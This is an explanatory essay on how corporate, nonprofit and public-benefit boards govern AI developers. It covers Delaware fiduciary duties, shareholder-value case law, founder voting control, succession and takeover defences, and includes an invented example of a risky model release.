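# Corporate and nonprofit boards in AI companies: shareholder value, mission and accountability

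## What a board does, and which boards govern AI companies

A board of directors holds final legal authority over an organisation. Companies, charities, universities and hospitals have boards. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the organisation from day to day, and can normally dismiss them. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, a board of perhaps seven to twelve people can, in principle, replace the management or stop the release of a product. Many people besides the companies' investors are affected by who chooses these directors and which goals the law requires them to pursue.

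Delaware is a leading state of incorporation for American companies, and other states have broadly similar rules. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the corporation's business or directs those who do. Shareholders supply the capital but do not run the company. According to the legal practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), shareholders entrust their money to directors, who must act in the shareholders' best interests.

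### Elections, votes and the chief executive

Shareholders elect directors, usually at an annual meeting and with one vote per share, but they seldom nominate the candidates. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sent to shareholders before its annual meeting in May, the board nominated twelve candidates, all sitting directors, and a board committee had sole authority to recommend them. Shareholders who wanted to nominate someone else had to follow a separate procedure.

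A company's charter, its founding legal document, can give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, as Anthropic's and SpaceX's charters do. It can also divide the directors into up to three groups and put only one group up for election each year, so challengers need two annual meetings to win a majority of a three-group board. Between elections, holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason, but on a divided board they normally need cause. If the holders of one class of shares elected a director, only they can remove that director without cause.

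Delaware applies the same default rules to nonprofit corporations, with "members" in place of shareholders. Many charities have no members other than the directors, who choose their own successors. Lawyers call such a board self-perpetuating.

Unless the company's own rules differ, a board of seven needs four directors for a quorum (the minimum for a valid meeting), and a majority of those present decides. A decision therefore takes four votes if everyone attends and three if only four directors do. The bylaws, a company's internal rules, can lower the quorum to a third of the board. For a board of seven that is three directors, two of whom could then bind the company. The bylaws can also require more than a majority. Without a meeting, directors can act only if they all consent.

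A majority of the board can adopt a strategy, delegate much of the board's authority to a committee or dismiss the chief executive. Some large steps, such as most mergers, also need the shareholders' consent. In a company with shareholders, directors normally cannot remove a fellow director, because that power belongs to whoever elects the directors.

A board works intermittently. Meta's full board met eight times in 2025, while its chief executive works on the company's business every day with a large staff. Meta's senior managers identify, assess and report on the company's main risks. The directors oversee that work and handle planning for the chief executive's succession themselves. Directors therefore learn about a company largely from the people they supervise. The law allows them to rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable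 care. But they should read what management gives them critically, according to Delaware's public guide to directors' duties. A chief executive can also chair the board that supervises them, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### What directors owe

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. Two of them, care and loyalty, apply in every corporation.

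The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must learn the material facts and consider them with reasonable diligence. If a chief executive proposes to buy a chip maker for $10 billion, directors who approve the purchase in ten minutes, without asking how management arrived at the price, risk breaching this duty. But Delaware's courts generally intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in the same position would do, and a company's charter may free directors from paying damages even then.

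The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, and not to use their position to enrich themselves. If a director secretly owned part of the chip maker and pushed the purchase through at an inflated price, careful study of the deal would not excuse it, and nothing in the charter could shield that director from damages. The duty also rules out breaking the law for profit. Directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the law and that senior managers follow them.

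For charities, some authorities add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to keep the organisation to the purpose stated in its charter. The directors of a charity set up to run a children's hospital may not close the hospital and spend the money on an art museum, however good the museum would be. Others treat this duty as part of loyalty, and Delaware's guide begins its account of loyalty with the charter. The duty restricts directors of a charity more than those of a company because a charity's charter names a purpose, while a business charter typically permits any lawful business.

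How much the duty of obedience requires of a board depends on how narrow the organization's purpose is. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) describes this structure as in effect a contract with the states of California and Delaware to pursue one mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. He adds that such a broad mission could presumably cover any number of activities, investments and structures. It is much harder to tell when an AI developer has stopped benefiting humanity than when a hospital has closed.

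Courts apply all these duties together with the business judgment rule, the presumption that a board's decision should stand if the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith, and if most of them had no conflicting interest. Suppose the chip maker's directors study the purchase for two months, take advice from bankers, and own none of the target. If they buy it and its chips turn out to be useless, the company has lost $10 billion, but the shareholders have no case. Delaware courts reason that sensible shareholders want directors to take risks, and that directors who feared a judge's hindsight would take too few. If most of the directors have a personal interest in a deal, the presumption may fail. The board then generally has to prove that the deal was fair, unless disinterested directors or shareholders properly approved it.

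So judges review how a board made a decision, but almost never whether the decision was wise. If an honest and diligent board decides badly, the people who elect the directors have to provide the remedy. The choice of legal form therefore matters more than the wording of the directors' duties might suggest.

### Three legal forms

American AI developers use three kinds of corporation. In the table, "surplus" means the money left over after an organisation has paid its costs.

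| Legal form | Whom directors serve | Who elects them | Who can sue them | Where surplus goes | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business corporation | The corporation and its shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf | To shareholders, or back into the business | Alphabet (owner of Google), Meta, SpaceX (owner of xAI) |
| Nonprofit corporation | For a charity, the purpose in its charter | Members, or the sitting directors | Mainly the state's attorney general | Back into the purpose, never to those in control | OpenAI Foundation |
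| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders, people whom the company affects and a stated public benefit, in balance | Shareholders, sometimes through a special class of shares | Shareholders; over the balancing duty, only those with a minimum stake | To shareholders, or back into the business | OpenAI Group PBC, Anthropic |

OpenAI appears twice because it consists of a nonprofit and a company. Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can appoint and remove all its directors.

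Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described the company to investors before it sold shares to the public, identifies it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. People often misclassify it as a nonprofit, but it has shareholders, who receive any profit it distributes. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026.

Anthropic is a for-profit public benefit corporation, but it is easy to mistake for a charity. "Public benefit" sounds charitable, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, looks like a charity's board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to how a nonprofit hospital's directors renew their own board. But the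 trust's right to elect directors gives it no claim on the company's profits and does not make Anthropic a charity.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Under Delaware's default rules, four votes are enough to replace a chief executive, so the trustees could have considerable influence over the company if their four directors voted together. Public shareholders have almost no influence because the company's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

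### Founders with a majority of the votes

That warning could also apply to a conventional company. The table lists shareholders as the people who elect a business corporation's board. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX this is true in law but rather misleading in practice, because all three have dual-class stock or something close to it. Founders and other insiders hold shares with many votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or none.

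At Alphabet, the insiders' shares carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52% of the votes while owning less than 11% of the company, according to the shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* from PRI, an international network of investors. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both men among the ten candidates for the board, so they could in effect elect themselves. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes, according to a parallel proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

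A board's most basic power is to dismiss the chief executive, but at SpaceX the chief executive, Elon Musk, holds that power himself. The rocket company became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired Musk's AI company xAI (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the company expected Musk to hold about 83.6% of the votes after the offering, enough to control the election of every director. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that vote. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), overseers of investment funds pointed out that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

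Stock exchanges relax their rules for a "controlled company", in which a single person or group has more than half of the votes. Nasdaq, for example, exempts such companies from its requirement that most directors be independent, meaning that they have no tie to the company that would interfere with their judgment. Meta qualifies but has kept an independent majority, and it classed eleven of its twelve board candidates in 2026 as independent. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use the exemptions for controlled companies. Anthropic is also a controlled company.

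There is a serious case for letting founders keep control. Meta's board defends the arrangement by saying it lets directors and managers concentrate on the long term, and investors keep buying the shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns suggest that powerless shareholders are not necessarily badly served. But they are weak evidence that founder control causes good results, because founders of the most promising companies can also most easily persuade investors to give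 up their votes.

Founder control takes away the ordinary shareholders' power to replace a board but doesn't change the board's goal. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk all own large stakes, so they lose a great deal of money when the share price falls. An investor who cannot outvote them can still watch the price and sell.

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed the goal as well. The OpenAI Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it controls, but it exists for a charitable purpose. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. If Anthropic's shares doubled in price, that would show that investors thought the company more valuable, but not whether it had developed AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", the public benefit named in its charter. When a share price can't measure a board's goal, directors have to decide what counts as success, and it is much less clear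 who could tell that they had failed or who could do anything about it.

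## Shareholder value: what the duty requires and why a single goal appeals

The board of a conventional commercial company can check every day what investors think the company is worth. Many lawyers and economists treat raising that worth as the board's whole job. They call this goal shareholder value, meaning the worth of the shareholders' stakes in the company. American courts generally take that to mean worth over the long run. Lawyers disagree about how strictly the law requires boards to pursue this goal, and economists about whether it benefits anyone except shareholders.

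### What the courts have required

Most discussions start with a dispute over dividends at the Ford Motor Company. In the year to July 1916, the company made a profit of about $60 million, and it held more than $52 million in cash. Since 1911 it had paid $41 million in special dividends, on top of a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, then announced that the special dividends would stop. The company would build new plants and cut the price of its car from $440 to $360, although it already could not meet demand. Ford said he wanted to "spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number". John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and ran a rival car company, sued for a larger dividend.

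In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled partly for the Dodge brothers. It ordered a special dividend of about $19 million but let the expansion go ahead, because the judges did not think they knew the car business better than Ford did. The court also wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue this end but may not replace it with another.

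Lynn Stout, a law professor, challenged the standard reading of the case in *Why We Should Stop Teaching Dodge v. Ford* (2008). She argued that the famous sentence was an aside in a dispute about a majority shareholder mistreating a minority, and that later courts have hardly relied on it. Rhee (2023) agrees that the remark was gratuitous. Ford may also have been seeking profit. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, points out that the company had a lucrative monopoly, needed cash for an enormous new factory and paid high wages partly to keep unions out. Ford could hardly explain this in court without putting off his workers and customers.

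Stout claimed more broadly that American law imposes no general duty to maximise shareholder value. A Delaware case decided two years later makes that claim harder to accept. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, the classified advertising site. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned the rest, ran the site much like a public service and did not want to earn more from it. When eBay started competing with them, they adopted a rights plan, which makes it prohibitively expensive for anyone to buy a large block of shares. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture from a future owner after their deaths.

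The Delaware court struck the plan down in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The judge wrote that he admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." According to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, he also cancelled a share issue that had diluted eBay's stake, but let the two men stagger board elections so that eBay could not elect a director on its own.

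In the same opinion, however, the judge wrote that under the business judgment rule, courts will not question a rational view that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost that protection because judges look harder at rights plans, which boards can use to entrench themselves, and because the two men barely tried to connect the culture with profit. The judge even sketched an argument they could have made, that free listings attract users whom employers and estate agents pay to reach. A board that made this argument and believed it could probably have kept the site almost entirely free.

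A board has less latitude when it sells the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware opinion that surveys the earlier cases, Laster (2024) describes how the cosmetics company Revlon ended up in court in 1986. A hostile bidder, Pantry Pride, had offered $47.50 a share, and Revlon's board responded by swapping some of the company's shares for notes, a form of debt. As the bidding rose, the notes fell in value and their holders complained. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $56.25 and announced that it would top any bid from a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little. The board then accepted $57.25 from Forstmann, which promised to support the value of the notes, and agreed to terms that shut Pantry Pride out.

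Delaware's Supreme Court found that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may look after other groups "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders", the judges wrote, but once the company is up for sale, shareholders have no long run in which to receive such benefits, and the directors' job is to get them the best price. Many of the noteholders had been shareholders a few weeks earlier, and many probably still were, but that made no difference. The rule remains in force. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026), a law firm guide, tells directors who sell a company or hand over control of it to take reasonable steps to get the best price available. A merger in which shareholders swap their shares for those of another widely held company does not normally trigger the duty.

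*Revlon* leaves open which investors count when a company has more than one kind of share. Trados, a maker of translation software, had sold its venture capital investors preferred shares, which carried a contractual right to payment ahead of the ordinary ("common") shares if someone bought the company. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Managers and other staff received $7.8 million under a bonus plan. The preferred shareholders received the remaining $52.2 million, less than the $57.9 million their contracts entitled them to, and the common shareholders got nothing. One common shareholder sued, arguing that the business was improving and that the board should have kept it going.

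Laster also decided *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013) in the Delaware Court of Chancery. He held that directors should generally prefer the common shareholders' interests to the preferred shareholders' contractual rights. Most of the Trados directors had conflicting interests, so they had to prove that the sale of the company was fair. The common shareholders received nothing from the sale, but the directors proved it was fair because the common shares had been worth nothing beforehand.

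Stout was largely right about what courts enforce, but less convincing about what Delaware's judges think directors are for. Laster distinguishes between the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, and the standard of review, which courts apply when directors are sued. Delaware's standard of conduct is demanding, because directors must try in good faith to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders. The usual standard of review, the business judgment rule, is lenient. A decision need only be, in the words of the Delaware court's opinion in *Trados*, "one logical approach to advancing the corporation's objectives". Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Laster quotes at length, wrote that directors must make shareholders' welfare "their sole end", within the limits of their discretion, and accused those who deny it of pretending.

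If an AI developer is organized as a conventional corporation, its board can delay a model for six months of extra safety testing with little risk of losing a lawsuit, as long as it believes, on reasonable information, that customers or regulators will reward the caution. Its legal position would be much weaker if it announced that the delay would cost shareholders money in both the short and long term and that it did not care about their losses.

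### Why shareholders come first

The economic argument for this goal starts from the order in which a company pays people, and does not depend on shareholders deserving the money. Lenders, employees and suppliers have contracts that set how much they receive, while shareholders get whatever remains, which makes them the residual claimants. In Laster's example, a company worth $100 owes $50 to its best-protected lenders and $20 to ordinary creditors, which leaves $30 for the shareholders. If the company's value falls to $60, the best-protected lenders still collect their $50, the ordinary creditors share the remaining $10, and the shareholders get nothing.

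Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel built on this in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). A lender who will collect $40 whether the company is worth $100 or $130 has no reason to want the better outcome, and will tend to oppose any risk, even one worth taking. Shareholders gain or lose with each dollar of the company's value, so they have the best incentive to see that it makes good decisions, and it makes sense for directors to make those decisions on their behalf.

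Stout objected that this describes a company in liquidation much better than one in business. While a company is solvent, its shareholders receive only what the directors choose to pay out, and the directors may spend a good year's surplus on wages or laboratories instead, as the Dodge brothers discovered. The objection is weaker than it seems, because shareholders who receive no dividend can still sell their shares at a price that depends on what buyers expect the company to pay in the end.

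A more serious difficulty is that people other than shareholders also hold claims that no contract fixes. If a company fails, an engineer who spent ten years learning its systems loses much of the value of that knowledge, and a supplier that built a factory only to serve it loses much of the value of the factory. Both bear part of the residual risk but cannot vote for the board. Legally, they are entitled only to what their contracts promise. Directors owe no duty even to the creditors of an insolvent company, although those creditors join the residual claimants and may sue on the company's behalf.

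### Whether a larger residual means a larger total

If everyone else's claim is fixed, an extra dollar for the shareholders is an extra dollar in total, so a board that maximises the shareholders' part also maximises the whole. The only weak point in this argument is the assumption that the other claims are fixed.

One way it can fail is through limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose the money they invested but need not pay the company's debts. Suppose a company has the same $70 of debts as Laster's but is worth $80. Its board can bet the business on a project that will leave it worth either $130 or $20, with equal chances.

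| | Without the bet | With the bet, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $10 | $30 |
| Creditors | $70 | $45 |
| Total | $80 | $75 |

The bet destroys $5 of value on average but triples the shareholders' expected payoff. They keep all of the gain if it succeeds, while creditors bear most of the loss if it fails. A board that considered only the shareholders would take it. Lenders know this and protect themselves with higher interest rates and contract terms that restrict what the company may do. The need for these protections shows that pursuing the shareholders' interest does not by itself raise total value.

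The economist Michael Jensen avoided this problem in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) by arguing that managers should maximise the long-run value of the whole firm, meaning its shares plus its debt and any other financial claims on it. By that measure, the bet is a mistake. But Delaware's judges have not followed him. In a footnote to *Trados*, Laster rejected a proposal that boards should maximise the combined value of common and preferred shares. He could not see why such a duty should cover the contractual rights of preferred shareholders but not those of creditors, employees and customers. So the more careful version of the economists' argument supports a goal close to the legal one, but not the same.

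A company with market power can also increase shareholder value while making society worse off. If it buys its only rival, for example, it can raise prices and earn more for its shareholders, while its customers lose more than the shareholders gain. Jensen accepted this. He claimed that society does best when firms maximise their value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. He thought dealing with both problems was the government's job.

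### Why one goal is easier to govern by

Jensen's best-known argument for a single goal applies whoever the residual claimants are. Suppose a board tells a manager to maximise both profit and market share. Up to a point, a lower price may increase both. Beyond that point, each further cut gains customers but reduces profit, and the manager cannot tell from the instruction whether to make it. He thought stakeholder theory, the view that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, has the same defect because it lists the people who matter but gives no rule for choosing among them. Managers can then defend almost any decision by naming a group it helped, and nobody can show that they have failed.

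Easterbrook and Fischel similarly complained that a manager who must serve both investors and the community can excuse poor service to either by pointing to the other. Laster raised a similar concern in the *Trados* footnote, writing that requiring directors to weigh several kinds of claim at once would lead to "a concomitant decline in accountability".

I find no easy way around this argument as far as it goes, but it goes less far than its admirers suggest.

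It shows that a board needs some rule for settling conflicts between its aims, but not that the rule has to be shareholder value. A board could also have a single objective if it maximised long-run profit minus the estimated cost of the harm its products do to outsiders. But someone would have to estimate that harm and decide how heavily to count it. The real advantage of shareholder value is practical, because the stock market sets a share price every day without anyone having to agree about values.

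Directors owe shareholders long-term value, which nobody can observe. The share price is only investors' current estimate of that value. It moves with interest rates and fashion, and it leaves out whatever managers know but have not disclosed. A board that rewards managers for raising the share price may also draw their effort away from work that the price does not reflect. Jensen recommended what he called enlightened value maximisation, which treats long-run value as the test of success and good relations with employees, customers and communities as means to it. This gives managers a single goal, but outsiders need considerable patience and judgment to tell whether they are meeting it.

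### When outsiders bear the cost

Laster illustrates externalities with a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a more expensive, cleaner one. The owners keep all the money the dirty process saves but bear only a little of the pollution, which spreads over the whole neighbourhood. A board that serves them will choose the dirty process unless something makes it too expensive.

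Defenders of shareholder value usually answer that the law should make harmful conduct too expensive, through regulation, taxes or liability for damage. Delaware's duty of loyalty supports this answer because it forbids directors to break the law for profit, even when the fine is small. Strine writes that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", although some scholars, including Easterbrook and Fischel, have argued that managers should break economic regulations when the profit exceeds the penalty.

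But the answer assumes that governments will write adequate rules, and companies spend money to influence those rules. Strine seems to have become less confident in it. In 2012 and 2015 he told critics of corporate behaviour to seek stronger regulation instead of pretending that directors had other duties. By 2021, as Laster notes, he was writing that corporate power had weakened the political process that was supposed to protect everyone else, and he was more sympathetic to reforming corporate law itself. When a technology is new, legislators also may not yet know what to prohibit.

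An invented example shows how much the two goals can differ. An AI company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that will earn it $20 billion. There is a 0.1% chance that the model will cause a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion and bankrupts the company. For simplicity, the table counts the $20 billion as the release's only benefit to society.

| Invented example | The company's shareholders | Society as a whole |
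|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss in a disaster | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss (0.1% of the line above) | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected result | Gain of $19 billion | Loss of $80 billion |
| Risk at which the release stops paying | 2% | 0.02% |

A board that maximises shareholder value should release the model, while one that serves society should hold it back unless the model's users would gain more than $80 billion beyond what they pay. Even if the two boards agree on every fact, they would make opposite decisions at any risk of disaster between 0.02% and 2%. It is hard to imagine anyone estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster much more precisely than to within that hundredfold range.

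Making the company liable for all the damage would not make the two columns match, because the company could pay only $1 trillion of the $100 trillion, and limited liability protects its shareholders from the rest. Liability works better for smaller harms. If the worst outcome cost $10 billion and the courts reliably made the company pay, its shareholders would bear the whole loss and would want the board to take all of it into account. The conflict is worst for harms much larger than the company. In those cases, only rules that apply before the release, or a board with a different goal, could change the decision.

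### Shareholders have other interests

Shareholders also breathe the air and would have to live through the disaster, but the table counts only their interest as owners of shares in one company. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that boards should serve what shareholders want overall, including their moral and social concerns.

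Hart and Zingales were responding to Milton Friedman, who thought that companies should make money and leave good works to the shareholders. They agreed with him about charitable gifts, since a shareholder can donate a dividend to a museum about as effectively as the company can. But Friedman's advice fails when the company can prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. One of their examples is Walmart's sale of high-capacity ammunition magazines. Walmart can stop selling the magazines, but a shareholder who worries about mass shootings cannot use a slightly larger dividend to undo the effect of those sales. The difference is far larger in the hypothetical release, where no dividend could pay to repair $100 trillion of damage.

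Hart and Zingales wanted companies to let shareholders vote on such policies to learn what they prefer. The votes would be informative, but investment funds would cast many of them on other people's behalf, and where founders hold a majority of the votes, as at Meta or SpaceX, the founders' preferences would decide the matter. The votes would also leave out people at risk who don't own shares. Laster writes that shareholders entrust capital to a company, not "their hopes and dreams," and Delaware law does not require boards to serve shareholders' welfare in this broad sense.

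James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried a narrower argument, based only on money. Most investors own shares in hundreds of companies. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023, and many of them are legally required to diversify. Diversified investors do well when the whole economy does. If Meta increases its profit by damaging teenagers' mental health or spreading misinformation, McRitchie argued, these investors may lose more on their other holdings than they gain on Meta. He concluded that directors' duty to shareholders requires them to consider the shareholders' whole portfolios. He also argued that Mark Zuckerberg, who held about $67.6 billion in Meta shares, had a conflict of interest because he gained far more from Meta's profits than he lost from any harm to the economy.

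The invented release shows why this is a serious argument. Suppose an investor has $100,000 in shares, including $1,000 in the AI company. The release raises the company's value by 2%, so the investor gains $20. If the disaster would wipe out half of the portfolio, a 0.1% chance of it costs the investor $50 on average. Out of self-interest alone, the investor should want the board to withhold the model. The same holds for any equally likely disaster that would destroy more than a fifth of the portfolio. The founder, whose wealth is nearly all in the company, should want the board to release the model.

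Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, which he thought so basic that no Delaware court had needed to say it. The older cases make little sense otherwise. The judges in *Revlon* ignored the shareholders' interests as noteholders. Courts that review a takeover never ask whether the seller's shareholders also own shares in the buyer, although shareholders who own both would be paying part of a high price themselves. Judges have long treated a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust the director, whereas McRitchie saw it as a conflict of interest.

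He also doubted that the change would do as much good as McRitchie hoped, and cited an objection by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock. An investor who owns shares in every company in an industry gains when those companies stop competing. A board that served such investors might cut output and raise prices, which would help their portfolios at the expense of customers. The interests of diversified investors overlap with those of society but are not the same, and considering only investors' interests leaves out people who own no shares.

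Laster accepted that externalities are a serious concern, but he thought Delaware's corporate law was the wrong tool for dealing with them, partly because companies that disliked strict rules could incorporate in another state. Founders who agree with McRitchie can write his goal into their company's charter, for which Laster drafted sample clauses, or form a public benefit corporation.

The ruling still allows boards to consider outsiders. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that Laster's broad phrasing obscures a board's freedom to limit the harm its company does, even though nobody can compel it to. The directors in the invented example could withhold their model and defend the decision fairly easily by citing the company's reputation or the regulation that a near miss would bring. They could also release it, and as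 long as the release was lawful and they had informed themselves in good faith, no shareholder could win a case against them over the $100 billion expected loss to everyone else.

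## Continuity: how commercial boards keep a company going

Directors who must maximise long-term value need a company that can last. Corporate law helps by giving companies an indefinite life. A Delaware corporation continues until someone takes legal steps to end it, unless its charter sets an end date. It keeps its assets and debts even if its founders die or its first investors sell their shares.

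### Capital that investors cannot take back

A corporation's indefinite life would be of little use if investors could withdraw their money at will. Suppose three partners each put $10 million into a workshop. Under traditional partnership law, if one of them left or died, the others might have to pay out that partner's share, perhaps by selling machines worth much less apart than together. If they had formed a corporation instead, the one who left could sell shares to somebody else, and the $30 million would stay in the business.

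In *Locking in Capital*, Blair (2003) argued that this feature explains why incorporation became popular in the nineteenth century. Unlike partners, shareholders could not take capital out unless the board approved, and the board represented the company even when its interests conflicted with those of individual shareholders. Blair accepted that lock-in sometimes led to abuses. Because of lock-in, the Dodge brothers had to go to court to get a larger share of Ford's cash.

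In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman called the legal separation of a company's assets from its owners' "asset partitioning". The familiar half of this is limited liability, which protects shareholders from the company's creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman thought the other half mattered more, because it protects the company from its shareholders' creditors. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, a bank can seize the shares but not the company's machines. Lenders therefore need to study only the company's finances, not those of thousands of owners. A nonprofit corporation is even better protected, since nobody owns shares in it that a creditor could seize.

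All of this depends on courts to enforce it. Zhang and Morley compared six historical societies in the *Yale Law Journal* and argue that strangers cannot cooperate on the scale of a typical business corporation without the support of a modern state. Late imperial China adopted a modern corporation statute, but few businesses used it at first.

### Succession and oversight

Even when the law keeps a company's capital in place, the company can lose its chief executive. Boards usually prepare for a sudden vacancy by agreeing in advance who would take over, and for a planned one by developing internal candidates over several years and comparing them with outsiders. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have guidelines that cover both. When the chief executive of McDonald's died of a heart attack in April 2004, the board named his deputy, Charlie Bell, as his successor within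 hours. Bell fell ill with cancer soon afterwards and resigned that November, and the board again had an experienced insider ready to take over. A board can't prepare nearly as well for the departure of someone like Elon Musk, who controls the vote on his own removal.

Directors also have to watch for dangers that could destroy the company. The legal standard comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, largely over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting to them on whether the company is obeying the law. Shareholders can win a case if the directors set up no system at all or knowingly ignored its warnings, but they seldom do, because they have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness.

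*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception, at least at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak traced to its products. The company recalled everything it had sold, closed all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders. A shareholder sued, alleging that managers had received repeated reports of listeria before the outbreak, but that the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report to it on food safety and no regular time for discussing it.

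Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because managers' efforts to comply did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety, the most serious risk for an ice cream maker.

An AI developer's directors would be unwise to go without regular reports on whether its models meet legal safety requirements. But the *Caremark* duty concerns compliance much more than business judgment. When Citigroup shareholders sued over subprime mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused in 2009 to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. Directors who receive proper reports and then approve a lawful but dangerous release are unlikely to be held liable under *Caremark*.

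### Takeovers and the *Unocal* test

A company can also lose its independence when an outsider buys a majority of its shares, even if its board opposes the sale. A board's main defence is the rights plan, or "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a steep discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level. To avoid triggering the plan, a bidder has to replace most of the directors with ones who will cancel it. If the directors' elections are staggered over several years, this takes two annual meetings. Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon note in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018) that the time and cost can deter a bidder altogether.

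Delaware's courts scrutinise how directors use these defences, since directors who fight a takeover may be protecting their own jobs. In 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for just enough stock to gain a majority. It planned to give the remaining shareholders debt securities of doubtful value. Even shareholders who thought $54 was too low had a reason to sell, because they might otherwise be left with the securities. Unocal's board responded by offering every shareholder except Mesa notes with a face value of $72 for each share.

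Delaware's Supreme Court upheld that response and set a test that still applies. The business judgment rule protects directors only if they show that they had reasonable grounds, after a proper investigation, for seeing a threat to the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to that threat.

Airgas, a distributor of industrial gases, is an example of how long a board can resist a takeover. Air Products, a larger company, tried to buy it in 2010 and won three of the nine seats on its staggered board. The three new directors reviewed Airgas's plans and agreed with the other six that the final offer of $70 a share was too low. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery let the board keep its poison pill, and Air Products gave up. In November 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share. American share prices rose by only about half in that time, so shareholders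 who kept their shares did well. But one case is not enough to tell whether boards with this much protection are usually right.

### Do staggered boards make companies more valuable?

Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen published the best-known evidence against staggered boards in 2005. They studied American companies from 1995 to 2002 and measured each one's value by Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of its assets divided by their value in its accounts. Cremers, Sepe and Masconale report in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?* (2019) that Bebchuk and Cohen found significantly lower values at companies with staggered boards. Many people concluded that protecting directors from removal harms shareholders.

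Comparing companies that have staggered boards with those that don't can be misleading. For example, a struggling company might have a Tobin's Q of 1.0 when its competitors have 1.4. If it staggers its board and its Q rises to 1.1, the comparison would still put it 0.3 behind, even though it gained value after the change.

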